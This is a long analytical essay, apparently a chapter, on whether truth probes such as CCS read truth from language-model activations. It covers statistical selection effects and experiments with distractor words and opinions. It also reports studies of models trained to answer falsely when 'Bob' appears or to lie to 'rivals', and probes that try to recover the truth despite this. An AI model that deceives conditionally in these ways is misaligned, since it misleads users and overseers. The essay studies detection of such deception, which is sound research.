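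They admit that their evidence for the first doubt is mostly conceptual. When they looked for cases in which CCS had clearly found another agent's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still gave the original hypothesis a 90–95% probability and blamed the result on a messy experiment. That seems high after a test that failed to find the effect, but the second doubt doesn't depend on it. They think the combination of loss, probe, optimiser and prompt has "too many degrees of freedom and not enough principled foundations". If they are right, researchers can vary the combination until a probe agrees with the labels, and each variation adds candidates that nobody lists.

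### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains why such a search weakens the evidence, but she doesn't reject every hypothesis built from the data. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, a test of a hypothesis is severe to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. Someone who averages a class's SAT scores builds the hypothesis about the class average entirely from the data, yet the hypothesis passes a very severe test because a false average wouldn't have fitted the scores.

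Mayo's opposite case is a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Investigators compared many infant training experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. They found a number of high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. With ten experiences and ten traits, for instance, there would be 100 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five of them even if none were related. Mayo therefore supports the statistical rule against looking through results to form a hypothesis and then counting the same results as a test of it.

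Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the SAT scores and another for the infant study. She replies that both express a single idea. For probes, the difference seems to lie in what the hypothesis is about. The claim "This probe matches 36 of these 50 labels" is like a statement of the class's average SAT score. Anyone can check it, and it is true however many probes the researcher tried. "This probe will do better than chance on other questions" is like the infant study's claim that weaning affects nail-biting. If the researcher froze one probe in advance, a useless probe would have had only a 1 in 770 chance of matching at least 36 labels, so the test was severe. If she picked the best of 1,000 useless probes, the chance of it matching that many would have been 73%.

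The 999 discarded probes affect the evidence for the one that remains, even though its weights and score would be the same without them. Bayesians can explain this through the prior probability that the probe is good. A score of 36 out of 50 is about 143 times as probable for a probe with 70% accuracy as for one that guesses at random. Someone who thought the probe had an even chance of being that accurate should now be 99% sure that it is. But if the probe came from a pool of 1,000 in which only one was expected to be that accurate, its prior was one in 1,000, and the score raises that only to about one in eight.

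On the Bayesian account, though, it matters which candidate wins. If there were good reasons to favour CCS and the other 999 candidates were random directions, scoring them too should barely weaken the evidence from a CCS win. The margin formula can allow for this, because the 5% risk can be divided unequally as long as the division is fixed before the researcher sees the labels. For example, a researcher could assign 4% to CCS on its default layer and prompt and share the remaining 1% among the other 1,023 candidates. With 400 labels, the margin would then be 7.0 points for CCS, almost as narrow as if it had been the only candidate, and 12.4 points for the others.

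### Choosing with only a few labels

Choosing reliably among prompts and training a supervised probe both take many labels, so anyone who can do the first could also do the second. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much published results had depended on labels used for such choices. They studied few-shot learning, in which a language model sees a handful of worked examples before answering. Researchers had often presented their methods as needing only a few examples while using many more to pick the prompt.

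One of their experiments covered 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompts for each and nine language models. The realistic user had five labelled examples and chose a prompt by cross-validation or by a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompts, which were identified using held-out labels, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

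Part of the 5 to 7 points may be luck. Each prompt's accuracy came from 120 test questions, and if the same questions were used to pick the best prompt and to score it, its score was too high. But the average prompt's score doesn't have this problem, and the realistic user barely beat it. A CCS user with five labels would probably also do slightly better than a random wording but worse than the best wording in a published comparison.

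Perez and colleagues also propose that, to be fair, researchers should compare a method that uses extra labels to choose its settings with supervised learning that uses the same total number of labels. By that rule, if researchers used 400 labels to choose a CCS probe's layer and prompt, they should compare the probe with logistic regression trained on those 400 labels, not with zero-shot prompting.

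Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in another branch of unsupervised learning, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled representation describes an image using separate numbers for separate properties, such as an object's colour and its position. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Training without labels produced some good models, but they couldn't reliably identify those models without labels. They also proved that unsupervised learning can't guarantee disentanglement without suitable assumptions built into the method or the data.

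### A million ready-made features

Sparse autoencoders give probe researchers far more candidates than CCS does. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each position in the list, called a latent, will correspond to a recognisable concept. Some sparse autoencoders have about a million latents. Using labels to choose one latent from a million takes 20 bits, and choosing 16 takes about 275, not counting the bits needed to fit their weights.

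In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes from sparse autoencoder latents for 113 classification tasks, mostly on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used the training labels to find the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted logistic regression to those latents. The probes were therefore supervised in both steps, although the latents themselves were learned without labels.

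Kantamneni and colleagues evaluate probes in a way that avoids reporting a lucky winner. They imagine a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and reports its score on separate test data. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the available methods didn't improve that test score. With plenty of balanced data, the new probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. They didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, even though they sometimes scored best in validation on as many as 40 tasks. A new method can win often through luck on the validation data, and choosing it then slightly lowers the test score. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many sparse autoencoders by test score could have made their probes look better than the ordinary ones.

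The choice of dataset matters too. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that read only the last token, the sparse-autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting it use all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, and giving the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens lowered it to 8.7%. Someone who happened to start with one of the favourable datasets would have reported a success without cherry-picking.

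A search can turn up real but irrelevant patterns as well as lucky matches. One latent separated newspaper headlines from Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUROC of 0.78, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers. Every test set had at least 100 examples, so luck is unlikely to explain a score that high. The latent probably matched a real feature of the headlines unrelated to their meaning, and fresh labels from the same source would have confirmed the result.

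### Using one test set again and again

So far the researcher has fixed all her candidates before scoring any of them. In practice people look at a score, change something and try again, which can inflate the final score much more. Suppose 100 probes guess at random on 400 questions, and the researcher reverses every probe that scores below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 100. The probes now average only 52%, but their small advantages add up, and the vote matches about 65% of the labels. The best single probe would have scored about 56%. With 400 probes, the vote matches 79%. On new questions, the probes and the votes would all average 50%.

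Each decision about whether to reverse a probe used one bit from the labels, so the researcher was choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ possible final votes. For that many candidates, the margin formula gives 30 points, twice the 15 points of false success. Counting only the 100 probes in the final report would give too small a margin.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. The researcher can use the held-out labels only through an algorithm, which compares each candidate's scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the algorithm reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The researcher learns so little about individual labels that she can check a great many candidates, as long as few of them overfit. With only 400 labels, though, the noise would probably hide the differences of a few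 points that people want to measure between probes.

There is good evidence that reusing a test set does less harm in practice than in theory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order. Each gain on the old test went with a somewhat larger gain on the new one, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had produced false progress. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for all the models.

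This is less reassuring for truth probes because they are usually tested on far fewer labels. The old ImageNet test had 50,000 images, so the margin would be only 1.3 points even with a million candidates. With 400 labels, which is closer to the usual truth-probe experiment, it would be almost 15 points. Researchers have tried far fewer than a million probes, though, and many of those resemble one another, both of which reduce the margin.

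### Choose on one set, test on another

The usual solution is to let labels choose freely and then test the winner on labels that had no part in the choice. Suppose a researcher has 800 labelled questions and the 1,024 candidates from 32 layers, 16 wordings and two signs. She could proceed as follows, with invented scores:

1. **List the candidates.** Before looking at any labels, she writes down every layer, wording and sign she intends to try.
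2. **Choose.** She scores all 1,024 candidates on 400 of the questions. The best one matches 74% of the labels.
3. **Test once.** She freezes that candidate, sign included, and scores it on the other 400 questions. It matches 71%.
4. **Shuffle.** She deals the 800 labels out at random among the questions, repeats steps 2 and 3 and records both scores. She does this 999 times.

The second score is usually lower, because the winner was probably a little lucky in the first round. Its margin is 6.8 points, compared with 11.5 for the first score, because she tested just one candidate on the second set. It remains valid even if she forgot to list some candidates, as long as she never looked at the second set while trying them. But if she dislikes the 71% and chooses again, she has used the second set to make her choice and needs a third set for the test.

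Shuffling shows what scores the whole procedure produces when the labels have no connection with the questions. If the candidates were independent, the best score in step 2 would average about 58%. Suppose it averages 56% and never exceeds 60% in 999 shuffles. The lower average shows that the candidates resemble one another, and shuffling accounts for this without the researcher having to estimate how similar they are. Since no shuffle reached 74%, the chance of reaching it by luck is at most about one in 1,000.

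In step 3, the shuffled score should average 50%. If it averages 52%, labels from the test have probably leaked into the choice, perhaps because the program picks the better sign for each test set. To detect this, the shuffled run must repeat every step that uses labels, including any supervised fitting. CCS doesn't need to be rerun, since its directions don't depend on the labels. All wordings of the same question must keep the same label, or the shuffled data will look more varied than the real data and the chance score will be too low.

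Neither fresh labels nor shuffling can show that the winner's accuracy is due to CCS. In the idealised model of random directions, when truth accounts for 10% of the variation in the activations, a random direction with its sign chosen correctly averages 60% accuracy, but the best of 1,000 reaches about 86%. When truth accounts for half of the variation, the best of 1,000 is almost perfect. These accuracies would hold up on fresh questions, because drawing random directions and using enough labels to identify the best one is a form of supervised learning. The researcher should therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 with random directions in place of the CCS directions and report how much better CCS does.

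The procedure restores full credit for the claim about the direction, because the frozen probe predicted the second set of labels. As a method, CCS shares credit with the 400 labels used to choose the candidate, so the fair comparison is with logistic regression trained on the same 400 labels.

The average accuracy over all 512 combinations of layer and wording, with a few labels used only to set the signs, better shows how CCS performs when labels aren't used to choose a combination. If that average is 64%, choosing the best combination added seven points. A user who has no labels for making that choice should then expect about 64% on questions of this kind, and needs some other way to tell which end of the probe means "true".

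## What agreement with human labels cannot tell apart

Suppose a researcher has avoided every problem described so far. She froze one CCS probe in advance, including its sign, and it matched 71% of a large set of fresh labels that had influenced neither the probe nor the language model. Luck can't explain this match, but other hypotheses predict it just as well as the hypothesis that the probe tracks truth.

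A probe that agrees with human labels might track what is true, what people would say is true, or some other property that happens to go with the right answer on these questions, such as whether the answer reads naturally after the text before it. Because people wrote the labels, the first two kinds of probe would give different answers only where the labellers were wrong.

When two hypotheses imply the same labels, those labels are equally probable under both. The ratio of the two probabilities stays at 1 no matter how many questions of the same kind we add.

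Mistakes in the labels don't help much to distinguish the two kinds of probe either. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and each probe predicts its own target correctly 71% of the time. The probe that tracks the labellers' opinions will match 71% of the labels, and the one that tracks truth will match about 70.2%. With 400 questions the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so this difference is too small to detect, and it favours the probe that tracks opinions.

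### Any division of the questions can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues preferred the first hypothesis because they thought truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share, so a search for consistency should find truth. Farquhar and colleagues answer this argument with two theorems in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

The first theorem covers any division of questions into two groups. For each such division, there is a probe with a CCS loss of zero that answers "Yes" to one group and "No" to the other. Take the division into questions that mention cats and questions that don't. Let h be 1 for a question that mentions cats and 0 for any other, and let the probe assign p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the formulas for CCS gives

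consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

averaged verdict = ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. This probe assigns full confidence to "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" The CCS loss can't penalise that, because it only compares the two halves of each question's contrast pair.

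The second theorem extends the result to probes with imperfect losses. Given any probe, we can construct another with the same loss that gives whatever verdicts we choose. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on a single question reverses the verdict without changing the loss. Swapping them on every question reverses the probe's sign, and by choosing which questions to swap, we can produce any set of verdicts. (Farquhar and colleagues instead replace each probability p with 1 − p, which requires a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.) The loss therefore leaves open the answer to each question separately, as well as the probe's overall sign.

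In both theorems, a probe is any rule that assigns probabilities to texts, but CCS searches only among linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe exists for every division, or that training would find it if it did. Which probe CCS returns depends on the prompt, the language model and the optimiser, and they see no robust argument that any of these will make CCS return a probe that tracks truth.

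Even a linear probe can normally satisfy the loss for almost any division of a small set of questions. For example, contrast pairs for 600 questions in a single wording give 1,200 vectors, while a linear probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights. A probe fitted to an arbitrary division would do no better than chance on new questions, so testing it on held-out labels would detect the problem. But a held-out test cannot rule out properties other than truth that the language model represents and that coincide with the labels on new questions too.

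### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by inserting rival properties into the prompts. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and the film-review dataset used in 2022. The standard prompt gives a review, then "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", and ends with "positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other.

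In the first experiment they added an irrelevant word to the end of every prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a pair received the same word. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and scored each probe separately on whether it identified the review's sentiment and whether it identified the added word.

CCS and the other unsupervised methods did well on sentiment until the extra words were added, when accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The first principal component and a standard clustering method then identified the extra word with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of the 50 starting points led to probes that identified the word 100% of the time.

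CCS could do this because a combination of the label and the word differs between the two halves of a pair. In every pair, exactly one half ends in either "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed". A probe that detects this combination is perfectly consistent, and it labels every Banana review "positive" and every Shed review "negative", so its answer depends only on the word. Chinchilla's activations must contain something like this combination, or no linear probe could have used it. A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because it would give both halves of a pair the same output.

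The second experiment was less artificial. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it included a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. It then asked for an opinion and continued, "I think it is", followed by the label. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This time CCS gave similar results from all of its starting points. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the methods picked up Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment only when she repeated it several times.

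Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results fit two explanations equally well. CCS may have discovered what Alice believes, or it may only be checking whether the label repeats the word in Alice's opinion, as one half of each pair does. The two explanations make the same predictions for every prompt in the experiment, so the experiment can't separate them, for the same reason that ordinary labels can't separate truth from other properties that match them equally well.

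In the experiment where Alice misnames the topic of any text about a company, she hasn't yet given an opinion on the text in question, so there is no word to repeat. Almost half of the CCS probes still reproduced her errors on company texts while doing well on other texts. The principal component and the clustering method mostly gave the correct topic.

The failures depended on the data. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to ordinary topic questions, the principal component still found the right topic, and a plot of the activations shows that the topic accounted for more of the variation than the added word did. They conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. This is nearly true by definition for principal components, but it is informative about CCS because its loss was supposed to select for something more specific.

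### Why the original benchmark showed none of this

A probe that tracks "Banana" scores 50% on sentiment, so even an ordinary test would have revealed the problem if the 2022 datasets had contained such a feature. But people who build a benchmark collect texts in which the labelled property varies clearly, and they have no reason to add something more conspicuous that varies independently of it. If truth is the most prominent difference left between the halves of a pair, CCS will score well whether it looks for truth or for whatever is most prominent. Ten datasets of this kind can't separate the two accounts, and neither could a hundred. (Canavan and colleagues built datasets in 2026 that lack this convenient property.)

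The experiments with modified prompts count against the criterion claim, that consistency and confidence pick out truth. They also weaken the method claim, because we should now expect CCS to fail on data with a more prominent feature. They don't count against the direction claim for the probes of 2022, because a probe with 95% accuracy on ordinary film reviews keeps that accuracy regardless of how CCS performs when "Banana" is added to the prompt.

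Burns and colleagues tried to test whether CCS tracks truth or only the answer that the language model is about to give. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as 42 for the square root of banana. They hoped that the model would imitate these and answer wrongly while its activations still contained the right answer. This seemed to work on UnifiedQA, because the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

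The result is weaker than it looks. The absurd answers barely affected the other five models, so those models provided no test. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted its answers without leading it to imitate falsehoods. When CCS used activations from UnifiedQA's decoder instead of its encoder, the absurd answers lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers.

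Burns and colleagues have better evidence from the DeBERTa model without extra training. CCS scored 93.7% on product reviews with that model, while calibrated answers from the model's own output scored only 71.6%, so CCS was doing more than copying the output. But this doesn't show whether CCS tracks truth or human opinion, because the two hardly differ for product reviews.

### Credit for the loss or for the pairs

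A match with labels can also be credited to the wrong part of the method. The two other label-free methods of 2022, the principal component and the search for two clusters, used the same contrast pairs as CCS but not its loss. Both work on the differences between the two halves of each pair. These are the accuracies in per cent, with T0 again left out of the mean:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean |
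|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Two clusters | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

The principal component achieves 98% of CCS's accuracy. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Emmons concluded in 2023 that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Leaving out T0 makes the gap look smaller, since CCS beat the principal component by 12 points on T0. But the two-cluster method, which doesn't use the CCS loss either, beat CCS there.

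Farquhar and colleagues found more support for Emmons on Chinchilla, where the simpler methods did about as well as CCS and varied less between starting points. They also found that CCS and the principal component gave the same answer more often than two independent methods would. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is 82% if both are right 90% of the time. Beating this figure is weak evidence, though. Some questions are harder for the language model than others, so even two unrelated methods would tend to fail on the same ones.

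Principal components are also not quite as innocent of consistency as this comparison suggests. Let u and v be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Both average zero, because the averages have been subtracted. The first principal component is the direction with the largest average value of

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv

The terms u² and v² are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The term −2uv is large and positive when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the comparison shows that the particular loss Burns and colleagues designed adds about one point. It can't show that consistency is irrelevant, since both methods reward a form of it.

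Other evidence also suggests that CCS probes don't owe their accuracy to being consistent. Roger reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything (0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)²). The trained probes often classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, and still chose the right answer because they scored the correct half higher. Burns replied that the difference between training and test questions matters little for an unsupervised method. That is a fair defence of using CCS, since one can always train it on the questions of interest, but consistency still doesn't explain the accuracy on test questions.

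A defender of the 2022 results can accept all of this and say the match is instead evidence that truth-related information is salient in contrast pairs, as Burns and colleagues also claimed. They expected the main remaining difference between the halves of a pair to relate to truth, and the success of the principal component is good evidence that it often does. This is a real discovery about language models, which could have stored the information in a form no simple method would find. But it gives less reassurance about new questions. CCS will work on them if truth is the most prominent difference there too, and without labels a researcher can't check this directly.

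### Five questions on which the rivals disagree

To learn whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion, a researcher needs questions on which most people are wrong. Suppose that whichever of the two the probe tracks, it gives the corresponding answer with probability 0.9, independently for each question. On a question where truth and opinion agree, both hypotheses then give the shared answer a probability of 0.9, and the ratio is 1. Now take five questions on which they disagree, and say the probe gives the true answer on four and the popular answer on one:

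P(verdicts | tracks truth) = 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.06561

P(verdicts | tracks opinion) = 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009

The ratio is 729 to 1, so someone who had given the truth hypothesis only a 1% chance against the opinion hypothesis should now give it 88%. All of this evidence comes from the five questions, because ordinary ones provide none on this point.

The figure of 0.9 is high for a method like CCS. If the probe matches its target only 71% of the time, a split of four to one gives a ratio of about 15 to 1. With so few questions, the result also depends heavily on each answer. A split of three to two would give a ratio of only 9 to 1, even with the figure of 0.9. The five questions also have to be independent, so they can't be five versions of one myth about the brain.

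The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A third possibility is that the probe tracks what a well-informed person would say. Such a person knows about the popular errors and answers all five questions correctly, so the ratio between this hypothesis and the truth hypothesis is still 1. Telling them apart would require questions that well-informed people get wrong.

### Finding such questions

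Common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are the easiest source of questions on which popular belief and the truth differ, and the correct answers are mostly uncontroversial. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Chinchilla, the two prompts that gave better results than the default both included an instruction to avoid common myths, and one also described a professor. These instructions may have helped the model express what it knows, or they may have made the views of a careful, well-informed answerer more prominent, so that CCS found those views. TruthfulQA can't distinguish these explanations, because a careful answerer would also be right about common myths.

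A probe that gives the wrong answer about a common misconception may still be tracking the language model's beliefs, because the model may have learned the misconception from people. A researcher needs some independent reason to think that the model has the correct belief before counting the answer against the probe.

Questions settled only after the language model was trained have a different advantage. Whether a particular bill passed the following year, for example, has a definite answer that can't have influenced the model's activations. But the activations then contain at best a forecast, which will usually resemble what people were predicting at the time. The truth differs from what people predicted only when the outcome surprised them, and in those cases the model's forecast was probably wrong too. A probe that gets these questions wrong may still be tracking the model's beliefs perfectly.

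The best questions would be ones the model can answer, most people get wrong, and someone can check by other means. Long calculations with misleading shortcuts might qualify, because a computer can supply the labels. The researcher would first need evidence that the model can do each calculation.

Researchers can also create the disagreement themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the true answer when the model stated a false one, so they don't merely track the model's output. They may still track what a competent person would say, since that person would also give the true answer.

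### What labels do for a supervised probe

If words like "Banana" and opinions like Alice's are assigned at random, they don't predict the labels, so using them doesn't help a supervised probe fit those labels. Logistic regression, which is supervised, worked well in all the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. When several properties fit the labels equally well, though, a supervised probe has the same problem as CCS. It could have learned any of them, and even a perfect score on held-out labels doesn't show which one.

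*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either, and the labels would be identical either way.

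One model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning, answered falsely in every evaluated conversation with a rival. In those conversations, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, so it ranked nearly every pair of cases in the wrong order. Measured against the prescribed answer, the same probe would score 0.994. When Jayabahu added labelled conversations with rivals to the training data, the AUROC for truth rose to 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating truth from the prescribed answer. And since the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

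Jayabahu also reports two supervised probes for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on different versions of the system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for truth and the other had 0.080. Matching the unseen labels in the ally conversations therefore gave no indication of which probe would fail with rivals.

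A supervised probe therefore has the advantage when a researcher has trustworthy labels for questions on which truth and a rival property differ. She can train the probe on some of those labels and test it on the rest. The CCS loss doesn't use labels, so with CCS she can use them only to check results or choose among candidates. But she has to think of the rival first, because labels separate truth only from properties that differ from it somewhere in the data.

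Labels that record a popular mistake are a bigger problem for a supervised probe than for CCS. Training on them pushes the probe towards the mistake, and reproducing the mistake raises its score on the held-out labels. CCS trains without labels, so it avoids this pressure, which was a large part of its original appeal. But CCS may still reproduce the mistake if popular beliefs are more prominent in the activations than truth.

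## Whether label-free probes hold up better on new kinds of data

A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks something correlated with truth can match the same labels on familiar questions and give different answers only when the questions change. If matching labels is stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth when the probe never used them, unsupervised probes should keep more of their accuracy than supervised ones on new kinds of questions.

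"Keep more" is a slippery standard, because a probe near chance has little to lose. Suppose CCS falls from 71% to 68% while logistic regression falls from 84% to 78%. CCS has lost half as much, but logistic regression is still ten points better on the new questions. The size of the loss bears on extra credit only if both probes start level. The claim to test is therefore that, for any given accuracy x on held-out familiar questions,

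E(new accuracy | familiar accuracy = x, no labels) > E(new accuracy | familiar accuracy = x, labels)

where E is the average over many probes. If this is true, someone who knows only a probe's score should trust the probe more on learning that it used no labels. Experiments in which one probe starts ahead answer a more practical question, which is what to use on the new data.

Researchers can apply a trained probe to new questions unchanged or retrain it on them. When the new questions have no labels, only an unsupervised probe can be retrained, and much of the original case for CCS depends on this.

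### From product reviews to other tasks

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. The possible answers changed between datasets, such as from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative", so a probe that had only learned which answer tends to be right would have failed. CCS trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points higher than its average when trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that the activations for right and wrong answers differ especially sharply when the task is easy.

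On average, then, this probe did no worse on the new task. But two choices in the set-up made transfer easier. The researchers subtracted averages separately for each dataset, so they had used unlabelled, balanced examples of the new task to re-centre the activations before applying the frozen probe. They also used whichever sign of the probe scored better on each test set.

An appendix plots the results of logistic regression on the same transfers, but the discussion covers only CCS, so there is no supervised average to compare with CCS's 71.8%. Logistic regression started from 83.7%, so it could have lost almost 12 points in transfer and still matched CCS.

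### Statements with "not" in them

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared supervised probes with CCS on much simpler material. Their statements follow fixed templates, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", "x is larger than y" and translations of Spanish words, and some datasets repeat these statements with "not". They added the negated versions because Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier supervised probes failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark report that the 2022 CCS probes had similar trouble, especially on models that generate text word by word, even though CCS doesn't use labels.

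When a statement is negated, the more probable wording is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability is 0.85 for plain statements about cities, −0.63 for negated ones, and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. A probe that had learned to detect probable text would therefore do very well on the plain statements but get most of the negated ones wrong.

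Marks and Tegmark trained three kinds of probe on the Llama 2 models and tested how well they carried over to other datasets: logistic regression, CCS, and a supervised probe that simply points from the average false statement to the average true one,

θ = μ_true − μ_false

They report that this last probe generalises as well as the other techniques, so a probe that uses labels matched CCS. They also explain why logistic regression can do worse than it should. If another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression learns a direction that avoids interference from that feature. This direction suits the training data but is further from the truth direction. Here, how a probe uses labels seems to matter more than whether it uses them.

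Contrast pairs give CCS one advantage on this material, though it has little to do with labels. A supervised probe trained only on plain statements could learn a feature other than truth, such as close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". If CCS receives a statement together with its negation, this feature has the same value in both, so relying on it would violate consistency. But a supervised probe gets the same protection once its training data include labelled negations, which is why Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on plain and negated statements together.

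Some failures to generalize come from the language model rather than the probe. In plots of Llama 2 13B's activations, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", whereas in the 70B model they separate along a common direction. If a model has no direction common to both sets of statements, no linear probe can transfer from one set to the other.

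### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* contains a harder test. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high. They also ranked the questions by difficulty and labeled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard.

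In the main experiment, the probes trained on Alice's easy questions and then had to find the true answers to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation people worry about, where they can check a model only on easy questions that it answers truthfully. The researchers used Alice's questions to choose each probe's layer and the sign of the unsupervised probes, so a wrong sign on Bob's questions would count as a failure.

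They measured success by the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, which averages 0.53, belongs to a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87 on average, belongs to a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's contexts. The table shows the shares, including those from an easier experiment that used questions of all difficulties:

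| Probe on contrast pairs | From Alice to Bob, all difficulties | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Both supervised probes beat both unsupervised ones in each experiment. When the scores are converted back to AUROC, logistic regression falls from about 0.85 in the first column to 0.79 in the second, and CCS falls from about 0.77 to 0.71. Each lost roughly 0.06 on the harder transfer, so CCS didn't hold up noticeably better, even though it started well behind.

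### Probes that start level

The same paper comes close to comparing probes that start with equal accuracy. It plots each probe's AUROC on Alice's easy questions against its AUROC on Bob's hard ones, for probes from every layer of every model. The first score predicts the second well for CCS and the principal component. It predicts much less well for supervised probes, because some that did well on Alice's questions, mainly in later layers, had learned to track the answer the model was about to give. Those probes were therefore wrong on Bob's questions when the model was.

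This is the best evidence that a label-free probe's accuracy should count for more than a supervised probe's. If two probes both score 0.9 on Alice's easy questions and nothing else is known about them, the supervised one is more likely to be tracking the answer the model will output rather than the true one. The unsupervised one is therefore more likely to be accurate on Bob's questions.

Much of this advantage disappears once we know more about the probes, as we would expect under weak predictivism. The failures cluster in later layers, and a researcher can see which layer a probe reads. The results in the table come from picking the earliest layer where a probe comes close to its best performance on Alice's questions, and the supervised probes do better under that rule. Few unsupervised probes scored high to begin with, and a supervised probe that only matches CCS on familiar questions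 is often one that nobody would choose.

The researchers attribute the steadier behaviour to an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, rather than to the absence of labels itself. They suggest that a supervised method with the same bias might do even better.

### Training on the new questions themselves

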